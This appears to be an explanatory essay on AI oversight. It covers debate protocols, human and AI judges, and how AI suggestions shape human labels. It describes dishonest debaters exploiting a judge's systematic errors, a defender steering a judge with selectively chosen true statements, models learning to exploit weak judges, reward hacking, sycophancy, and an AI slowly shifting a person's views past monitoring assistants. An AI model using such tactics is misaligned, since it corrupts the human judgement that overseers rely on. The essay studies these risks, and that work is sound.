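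Now suppose the labeller's errors are systematic, so that a certain kind of correct step always looks wrong to her. A dishonest challenger attacking a correct figure can lead the debate to any step it likes, because it chooses which half to examine each time. If it knows her weaknesses, it wins whenever at least one of the 1,024 steps is of the kind she misjudges. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being of that kind, the challenger will almost always win. Even if the chance is only 0.01%, so that she judges 99.99% of randomly chosen steps correctly, it will win about 10% of the time. Adding judges who share her weakness wouldn't help.

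Irving and colleagues' own experiment shows something similar. They trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels and used it as the judge, so no person took part. Two AI debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

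When the classifier saw random pixels, its errors were spread over many digits. In the debates, it mostly erred when the liar passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't point to a dark gap that ruled out an 8. Debate removed most of the classifier's errors, but a liar could deliberately cause the ones that remained, and the rules prevented the honest debater from correcting them.

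The equivalent in people may be belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion rather than by its logic. Irving and colleagues suggested taking majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge with confidence. They argued that debate works above some threshold of judge quality, but didn't know whether people are above it.

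Exploiting a judge's biases is now called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that shows how a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that proposes diverse juries as a possible defence. In 2025, Irving and the UK AI Security Institute had also recommended using several judges.

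### Treating human judgement as an oracle

Several theoretical papers use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to work out how little human judgement a debate could need. The 2018 version of the theory assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, an honest debater may be unable to state the midpoint of a very long computation, because finding it could take more steps than the debater can carry out.

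Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater can win with a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without revealing how. The debaters consult it by predicting what a person would say, while the judge asks an actual person. Human time is therefore measured by the number of questions the judge asks.

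The main result is that the number of human judgements needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the argument. If an AI drafted a legal contract, developers could train it by showing raters a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. After training, the two AIs still debate, but without consulting a person. Users trust the first AI's output unless the second finds a flaw, so every verdict from then on is derived from the human judgements made during training.

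A fixed number isn't necessarily a small one. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the version for questions on which people's answers vary. At each step, the defender reports the probability of a "yes", and the challenger can stop the debate and dispute the report. The judge then collects this many independent answers to the disputed question:

r = 192 × d² × log 100, where d = 150K

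K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in people's answers. If K is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the judge needs about 20 million answers. If K is 10, it needs a hundred times as many. The judge needs so many because even an error of 1/600 in the reported probability can count as a mistake. People writing proofs like this rarely look for the smallest possible number, so a practical version might need far fewer.

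These protocols also require the defender to write out its whole argument in enough detail for people to check any part of it. In the halving game, the defender gives details only where the challenger asks for them. But debates that work this way have the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest defender can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the challenger can't find the false one, even if both AIs know that one exists. The problem has appeared in experiments as well as in theory.

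To reduce the problem, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two AIs different jobs:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

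The prover gains nothing by hiding an error that neither AI can find. The estimator wins in that case, because it can give low probabilities and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

But an estimator can use the same tactic against a sound argument. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to be true, and the estimator gives each a 99% probability. Each estimate looks reasonable, but together they give the conclusion only a 37% chance. An honest prover can therefore count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion. If every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the prover loses even though the claim is true. The protocol accepts this loss of some true claims in order to keep out false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original main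 theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

The prover-estimator protocol aims for few human answers, and the debate follows only one subclaim at each level. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much of a debate the judge has to read. In the paper's protocol, the defender writes down the result of every step and the challenger names one that is wrong. For a computation with 1,024 yes-or-no steps, the judge reads 13 bits, of which ten identify the step the challenger named, one gives its result and two give its inputs. The paper's figure for an input of a million bits is around 20. The judge checks these bits by a fixed rule, and the paper leaves open how the number changes when the judge has to consult human values.

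| Protocol | Human input per debate | What it assumes about that input |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | One verdict | The judge is good enough to recognise the better argument |
| Doubly-efficient, when people's answers never vary | A fixed number of answers | Every answer is correct |
| Doubly-efficient, when people's answers vary | A fixed number, about 20 million if K is 1 | Answers are independent, and the share of people who say "yes" is the correct probability |
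| Prover-estimator | Few answers | Every answer is correct |
| Query counting | About 20 bits read for a million-bit input | The judge follows a fixed rule without mistakes |

None of the oracle models accounts for systematic human error, because each defines the right answer as the one that human judgement supports. The second doubly-efficient protocol allows for disagreement between people, but it treats a misconception as true if most of them share it. These proofs show that a few human judgements can stand in for a great many, so the few will lead to a wrong conclusion if the many would have.

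*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to use a single AI, instead of two, to convince a judge about a computation that consults an oracle. This is hard because, as the 2023 paper explains, some of the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover are false when the computation can consult an oracle. Competition between two debaters was a way around that problem.

### Steering a judge with true statements

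A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other questions. In Holland and colleagues' example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. The defender correctly argues that it is, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true arguments show that the bridge is unsafe, so the defender picks the ones that also suggest neglect. The judge never assesses the claim about maintenance, and the challenger has no false statement to attack.

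They prove a version of this for the protocol in which the defender reports a probability at each step. Suppose the defender knows something that the judge isn't asked about, such as whether maintenance was neglected. The defender adds a tiny amount, Δ, to every probability it reports if maintenance was neglected, and subtracts Δ if it wasn't. The challenger estimates these probabilities from samples, so it can't distinguish a small enough shift from sampling error.

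They show that as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), the shift changes the defender's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. They also show that the information the transcript reveals about maintenance grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it has revealed about as much as it can. If K is 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so the defender would need millions of steps to reveal much. The paper's discussion gives the growth as Δ times the number of steps, which would make thousands of steps enough, but the theorem has Δ². The results assume that few steps are close to certain and that the judge doesn't already know the hidden fact.

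Holland and colleagues prove that the information reaches the transcript, but not that a person would notice or believe it. Nobody is likely to read a pattern of 0.04-point shifts. The bridge example seems more worrying for human judges, because people do draw conclusions from the choice of evidence, but it is an illustration and not part of the proof. It resembles the earlier case in which an AI picked a labeller's documents only to favour answer B.

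As a remedy, they also let the challenger object to drift. It can ask the judge to compare the defender's reports with human answers over the last W steps and to rule against the defender if the average difference is too large. Averaging reduces chance errors, so the judge can detect smaller shifts, and multiplying W by 100 makes the smallest detectable shift ten times smaller. An honest defender with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a defender that keeps shifting its reports by a detectable amount wins less than 1% of the time.

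Examining W steps instead of one takes the judge more work and may mean asking people more questions. The remedy also stops only shifts in a consistent direction. A defender that raised and lowered its reports on alternate steps would have an average difference near zero. If people judge only whether the bridge is unsafe, averaging will not show that the defender chose its true arguments to suggest neglect.

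### Can an AI judge stand in for the person?

Early experiments gave some evidence that debate helps judges who know less than the debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges with limited access to a text could work out the truth from debates in which the debaters quoted the text. Later studies found less benefit when judges could see everything the debaters could.

Carro and colleagues tested people and AI systems on the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 human participants were recruited online, and each took part in one of five conditions. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that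 supersonic aircraft never existed.

People who judged alone were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. The percentages imply a group of 92, with correct answers rising from 38 to 53. The improvement is statistically reliable, but the final accuracy is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Other participants heard a single AI argue for one of the two statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so an AI's arguments helped only when another AI opposed them.

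Combining verdicts also raised accuracy, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers grouped participants afterwards and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. People were more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion conditions, they were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did in only 27.6% of cases.

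The AI judges started from a much higher level:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically reliable change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

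Human judges improved more with debate than most of the models did, but almost all of the AI judges were still more accurate than people on these statements. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, which would have left debate little to add. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about questions whose answers the judge doesn't know.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a correct or a mistaken belief about each topic. Debate then reliably raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8% to 60.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the model was assigned a mistaken belief. These results are weak evidence about how models revise beliefs, because a model told both to take a view and to revise it if the arguments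 are good enough may be following one instruction more than the other.

Using more AI judges didn't help much either. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outvoted judges gave way during discussion more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). Panels that mixed different models and personas showed the opposite pattern. In seven-judge mixed panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, whereas seven copies of one model provide little more independent judgement than one copy.

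*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a more favourable result with AI judges alone. One AI proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison used the same setup without the critic, so the proposer simply argued for its solution.

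They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The last column below shows how often judges did some checking of their own when they reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Gain from adding a critic | Judges that checked, without a critic → with one |
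|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, not reliable | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not reliable | 67% → 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain was 7.3 points, which was still statistically reliable. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges in these pairings approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge more often just summarised what the critic had said. The two conditions always occurred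 together, so five pairings are too few to separate their effects.

A human judge's verdict would be authentic if the judge checked the critic's claims, and derivative if the judge just repeated them. Elasky and colleagues also found that in the successful pairings the judge's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's. On these problems the judge's verdict was therefore worth little more than the critic's own, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable to the critic's opening statement.

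The two experiments gave AI judges quite different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. A judge that can see a program can work through the critic's counterexample and check whether the program fails. Carro and colleagues' judges had nothing to check a claim about 1970s aviation policy against, so they had to rely on their existing beliefs and on which argument sounded better. The debaters in that experiment also had to defend assigned statements, one of which was always false, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a correct solution. Debate seems to help an AI judge when it reveals something the judge didn't know and can check.

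Both experiments measured verdicts without training the debaters on them. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback did. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing the task well. In mathematics, researchers can detect an exploited judge by comparing its verdicts with known answers. For work without known answers, such as the sixty-page reviews, they would need verdicts from people who had checked the disputed points themselves.

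## How far does AI help change the judgement a person gives?

Most people who judge with AI help, unlike the judge in a debate, see a single suggestion, which they can accept or change. Developers who use this setup rely on people to change bad suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how often people accept them.

### What suggestions do to labels

The main material was 200 quotations from small-group conversations about vaccines and health in New York in 2022. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five online workers read each quotation and picked every label that applied. A quotation received a label if at least three of them picked it.

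One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels. The first saw them as a line of text under the quotation, the second saw the same line with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw them as choices already highlighted on the form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 quotations from conversations in Boston, which had 41 labels. In all, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, and each person took part in only one condition.

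The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the New York groups also chose.

| Workers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't make them less influenced, since the overlap stayed in the same range. Highlighting had the clearest effect on unanimity, which rose from 8% to 38%. With Llama's suggestions, the overlap was 65% when three of five had to agree.

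This comparison applies the counterfactual test to a group. Roughly half of the suggested labels that assisted workers chose were ones that unaided workers would not have chosen. These are not necessarily all derivative judgements. A worker looking for 20 themes can easily miss one, and a suggestion may only have drawn her attention to something she then found in the quotation herself. The totals don't distinguish these cases from ones where the worker simply accepted the suggestion.

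The suggestions didn't save time either. Unaided workers spent 54 seconds on each New York quotation, and those with GPT-4's help spent 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the difference. The assisted workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the built-in comprehension questions about as often as everyone else.

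The change in labels was large enough to alter what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided workers found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, which made data by far the rarest of three personal motives. With GPT-4's text suggestions, workers found 19, and data tied for second most common.

### Grading a model on labels it influenced

People often use labels like these to measure how good a model is. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the right labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

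F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect model, and low if either precision or recall is low.

If unaided workers find a theme in 10 quotations and the model reports it in 20, including six of those 10, the model's precision is 6/20, its recall is 6/10, and its F1 is 0.40. If the workers then see the model's suggestions, keep their original 10 quotations and accept 10 of the 14 extra ones, the answer key grows to 20 quotations, of which the model found 16. Its precision and recall are then both 16/20, and its F1 is 0.80. The model's output is the same, but its score doubles because its suggestions changed the answer key.

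Schroeder and colleagues found a change of about this size. GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The largest gain was for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Its score did not rise for discussion of the post-pandemic future, where it was already 0.81.

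GPT-4 may have been right and the unaided workers wrong, which would make the assisted labels better. These themes are subjective, and agreement between unaided workers was low to medium in an earlier check. But nobody can tell from the assisted labels whether GPT-4 was right, because the score would also have risen if workers had accepted bad suggestions. Agreement between workers is the usual sign of careful labelling, but it also rises when everyone sees and accepts the same suggestion, even a bad one.

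Using one model to help grade another may not prevent inflated scores. Llama had an F1 of 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's labels, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided people. Labels that GPT-4 had influenced would probably raise Llama's score too.

Schroeder and colleagues note that experts, or people with ties to the community, might resist suggestions better than online workers. The experiment's tasks also had no settled answers, so it couldn't show whether people reject demonstrably wrong suggestions.

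### Checking an answer you have already seen

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who knows that an AI is usually right starts with a belief about its answer, and may check that answer less critically than she intends.

In their main experiment, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. For every question:

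1. The participant gave a probability for each answer.
2. She read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. She knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The true figure was 75%.
3. Half of the participants also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.
4. She revised her probabilities.
5. She researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, then gave her final probabilities.

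Overall, participants who had the research questions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that is not statistically reliable. In the first of two waves, participants with the research questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave, which offered a $15 bonus for every correct answer, there was no reliable difference.

In both groups and both waves, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the work, quotes a participant who found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

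Some of this extra confidence may be reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research would expose half of the AI's errors and never cast doubt on a right answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, a search that finds no problem should raise confidence in its answer to 86%. The extra confidence is misplaced on the questions the AI got wrong, but it is justified on average. If the research would expose hardly any errors, though, finding no problem should barely raise confidence. That may be closer to what happened here. Experts who looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

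The research helped somewhat, since participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But their scores look much like those of people who mostly deferred to it. Someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer would score 75%, and the participants without research questions averaged 74%, with a standard deviation of only four points.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people with AI help, and two others scored 50% and 58%. This pattern is consistent with the AI's answers helping the weakest judges and holding back the best, but ten people outside the randomised groups are too few to confirm it.

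### Deference can look like teamwork

Recchia and colleagues first ran a smaller experiment in which 192 people could question GPT-3.5 in conversation. Each person had four questions, and the model's initial answer was right on three of them. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, reliably worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting the initial answers. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's initial answer than the others did and, in an unplanned analysis, were right more often when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher.

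These results are less hopeful than those of a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. They suspect that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. The pattern didn't appear on questions about a long story, where that strategy would have been little use.

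This strategy can work well. Suppose a labeller knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-option questions and defers to an AI on the rest. If the AI is right 75% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't, she scores 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%. That beats the AI's score and the 65% she would get by guessing where she doesn't know. But she never catches an AI mistake on a question she couldn't already answer, and 70% of her verdicts are derivative. With a better AI that is right 98% of the time, she scores 98.6%, which is only 0.6 points above the AI's own score, compared with 7.5 points before.

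### Help that raises accuracy

Bridgers and colleagues make the best case for giving people AI help. To see what kind of help works, they ran ten experiments at the same time on the 280 sentences where their fact-checking AI was least confident. In one experiment raters had no help, and in the other nine they saw different parts of the AI's work.

People without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only one kind of help reliably improved on this. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted from them, with no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. The other kinds look different once we separate the sentences that the AI itself would have rated correctly from those it would have got wrong:

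| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted passages | 79.3% | 64.0%, not a reliable change |
| The AI's verdict and its confidence | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
| Passages, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Reliably worse |
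| Passages, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Reliably worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Bridgers and colleagues call it over-reliance when help makes people less accurate on the sentences the AI gets wrong. Raters who saw passages, reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than people without help where the AI was right, but their overall accuracy was close to that of people without help. This implies that they were right only roughly 40% to 50% of the time where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people without help.

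Showing raters the search results and passages also improved the final ratings, which combined AI and human judgements. Developers could accept the AI's rating where it was confident and use the majority rating from humans elsewhere. This procedure was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they had this help, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Part of the two-point gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and many of the raters had done the task before. In a third wave, with experienced raters and no help, the same procedure was right on 90.3%.

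Practice removed the benefit of the passages. In the third wave, they no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and people did reliably worse with the full output, including verdicts and confidence, than with no help. A developer who relied on a test with beginners would have kept showing the passages after they stopped helping.

### Independence and competence

People who see an AI's verdict usually become more accurate if the AI is more accurate than they are, but they also become less likely to notice when it is wrong. The raters who saw passages, reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points where the AI was right and lost perhaps 15 where it was wrong. On sentences that the AI gets right 60% of the time, the net gain is about three points. If the same effects held over all the sentences, of which the AI got 87.7% right, the net gain would be about 11 points.

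Judged by average accuracy, the case for showing people the AI's verdict therefore gets stronger as the AI improves. But if people are meant to check the AI, the sentences it gets wrong matter most, and on those, seeing the verdict makes people's judgements worse.

The quoted passages are the best exception in these studies. They made people more competent without measurably increasing over-reliance, and they left people to reach the verdict themselves, although the AI still chose what people read and could slant the selection. The evidence for showing arguments on both sides is mixed. Such arguments seemed to help people reject wrong answers in Recchia and colleagues' smaller experiment but had no reliable effect on Bridgers and colleagues' raters.

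### Influence on the next judgement

These effects all concern AI help with the case being judged. Seeing thousands of AI verdicts may also change how a labeller judges later cases without AI help.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, looked for this kind of learning. They showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy, and when a pattern is hard to learn, a model can improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. When Glickman and Sharot trained the same classifier on random labels, 53% of which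 were "more sad", it gave that answer every time.

Fifty new people then did the task with the classifier. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. They did so in 33% of the trials where the two answers differed. More importantly, their first answers also shifted. They said "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier, 56.3% over the trials with it, and 61.4% in the last block. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer would not remove this drift, because the people in this study already did that.

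People who worked with other people's answers showed no such drift. In two further groups, people who worked with the classifier but believed it was a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who worked with human answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6%. So both the classifier's more consistent bias and people's trust in AI seem to have contributed to the drift.

In a second task, people estimated what share of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points raised people's estimates by about two points, and by more in a follow-up that used only that algorithm. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. If labellers misjudge an AI's influence in this way, a developer can't measure that influence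 by asking them.

Glickman and Sharot took these measurements while people were still working with the AI, so they don't show that the drift lasts for days or even hours. Guessing the mood of faces after half a second is also very different from fact-checking, where a person can look things up. Glickman and Sharot report a similar bias after people saw pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures, and people who had seen them were then more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. They made these judgements without an AI's answer beside each one, but still within the same experiment.

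Trust can also grow with use. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI, which flatters and agrees with its users, increased their trust in it and dependence on it. Labellers who depend on an AI this way would presumably defer to it more often.

A drifted first answer is still an authentic judgement under the working definition, because the person looked at the faces and answered before the AI gave a verdict on them. But in the last block, about one answer in nine was "more sad" where it would earlier have been "more happy", probably because of the AI's previous verdicts. A dataset of such answers is partly derivative even if every answer is correctly labelled "human, unaided".

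### One model and many people

When many people influence a model and the model influences all of them, each person can mistake their own opinion, repeated by the model, for independent support. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe mathematically when this leads a group to settle permanently on a false belief, which they call lock-in.

In their model, people try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person makes fresh observations, reports a belief to an AI, and hears back a belief that combines everybody's. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The mistake is that people treat what they hear from the AI as new evidence, although some of it is their own earlier opinion. With N − 1 people and one AI, each round trip multiplies the weight of the opinions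 in circulation by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is below 1, old opinions fade and fresh observations eventually lead everybody to the truth. If it is above 1, old opinions gain weight exponentially while fresh evidence adds up only at a steady rate, so early errors eventually outweigh it. With 100 people, the number reaches 1 when the weight on both sides is 0.1. At 0.11, the weight of an early opinion grows about 45-fold in 20 round trips, while at 0.09 it shrinks to 1.5% of its original size.

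This result, which makes lock-in look easy, depends on people never realising that the AI has learned from them. Qiu and colleagues point out that weights won't stay fixed, because people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than people.

Their other evidence is weaker. They simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had another copy summarise everyone's opinions and send the summary back. On four controversial topics, the simulated people converged on extreme views, but no real people took part. They also analysed messages from 167,062 users of a site that offered free access to ChatGPT. The trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in those messages tended to worsen when a new version of the model replaced the old one. But over the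 whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures suggested that variety fell after updates, but only two were statistically reliable. They aren't certain why the drops occurred, and a narrower range of topics doesn't show that users held false beliefs.

This work is most useful for oversight because it questions developers' assumption that preference labels are information from outside the model. If labellers have been using the model, some of that information came from it. When a new version agrees better with people, its judgements may have become more like theirs, or using the previous version may have made their judgements more like the model's.

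### How an AI differs from a book or a colleague

This kind of influence is not new. Our labeller learned from textbooks that warfarin and ibuprofen are a bad combination, and her colleagues have shaped her idea of a careful answer, but nobody would call her verdicts derivative because of that. Influence can also improve people's judgement, as the accurate algorithm did in Glickman and Sharot's study. Developers couldn't find labellers free of all influence, and they wouldn't want to use them.

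Scale is one difference, since a single AI model can advise every labeller on a project. Popular textbooks also reach many people, but an AI model can take in its users' answers and return them as advice. In Qiu and colleagues' model, this feedback loop drives lock-in.

Uniformity seems more important. Labellers who all consult one model can pick up its mistakes, so they are more likely to err in the same way than labellers who learned from different teachers. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, workers agreed unanimously far more often when they saw the same suggestions, even though they never discussed their answers.

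The most serious difference between AI help and other influences on a labeller, such as a textbook, is that her verdicts help to train the AI. Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever she and others approved. If some answers win approval by gradually shifting her standards, training will favour those too, even if no one intends it. Salespeople and lobbyists also profit from changing people's minds, but we know this about them and don't usually rely on their customers to judge whether they are honest. Neither Glickman and Sharot nor Qiu and colleagues trained an AI to win the approval of the people it was influencing, so their results don't show how strong this effect would be.

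### Telling manipulation from conversation

An AI could deliberately shift people's standards through ordinary conversation. One participant in an online forum discussion had described a future in which AI assistants screen a person's messages and warn of each one's likely effects. Another asked what such an assistant could do about an attacker whose AI chats with somebody about morality for months, always sounding like a normal person, to bring them round to a particular view.

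The questioner considered a filter that predicts what an honest speaker would naturally say and flags anything unusual. But honest people change their minds. Someone who reached an unexpected moral view by thinking would look compromised, and their own assistant might warn them not to mention it in case they were blocked. The filters' predictions would then influence which views people could persuade one another to accept. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to work together to correct them, because trying to would look like another attack.

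The other participant preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than guess at the sender's motives. To pick the most persuasive of several natural-sounding messages, an attacker must predict how persuasive each one will be. An equally capable assistant could make the same prediction and see that the chosen message pushes towards the attacker's view. One such message might occur by chance, but after several the assistant would notice that the errors all pushed the same way.

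Both sides can be right, depending on what the assistant can see. Suppose the attacker always sends the most persuasive of four natural messages. An honest speaker would send that one about a quarter of the time, and ten times in a row in fewer than one in a million conversations. An assistant that knew the four options would catch the attacker quickly, but the actual assistant sees only the message that was sent. If the messages keep leading towards one conclusion, someone may have selected them, or the conclusion may be right and good arguments lead there. The assistant's defender conceded that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation to compare a real conversation with, and that the two cases are hardest to tell apart when the right answer depends on things that only other people know.

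A labeller working on a hard question is in much the same position. She relies on an AI because it knows things she doesn't, so she can't easily tell whether a series of helpful remarks has taught her something or steered her. A second AI could watch for steering, but it would need to be about as capable as the first, and she would have to decide whether to trust its verdict too.

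## Can anyone check that a judgement came from a person?

Developers can log the AI help that their own labelling software offers, but not help from a chatbot that a labeller opens on her phone. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models for using chatbots this way.

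The contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, and some projects employ more than ten thousand of them. Cox obtained internal documents, including rules for the contractors who review other contractors' work. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, including AI translation and Grammarly. They also may not run suspicious work through detection tools such as GPTZero, which the rules describe as unreliable. Instead, they should judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Signs of AI use include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work. Reviewers should never explain their suspicions, because that would teach people what to hide.

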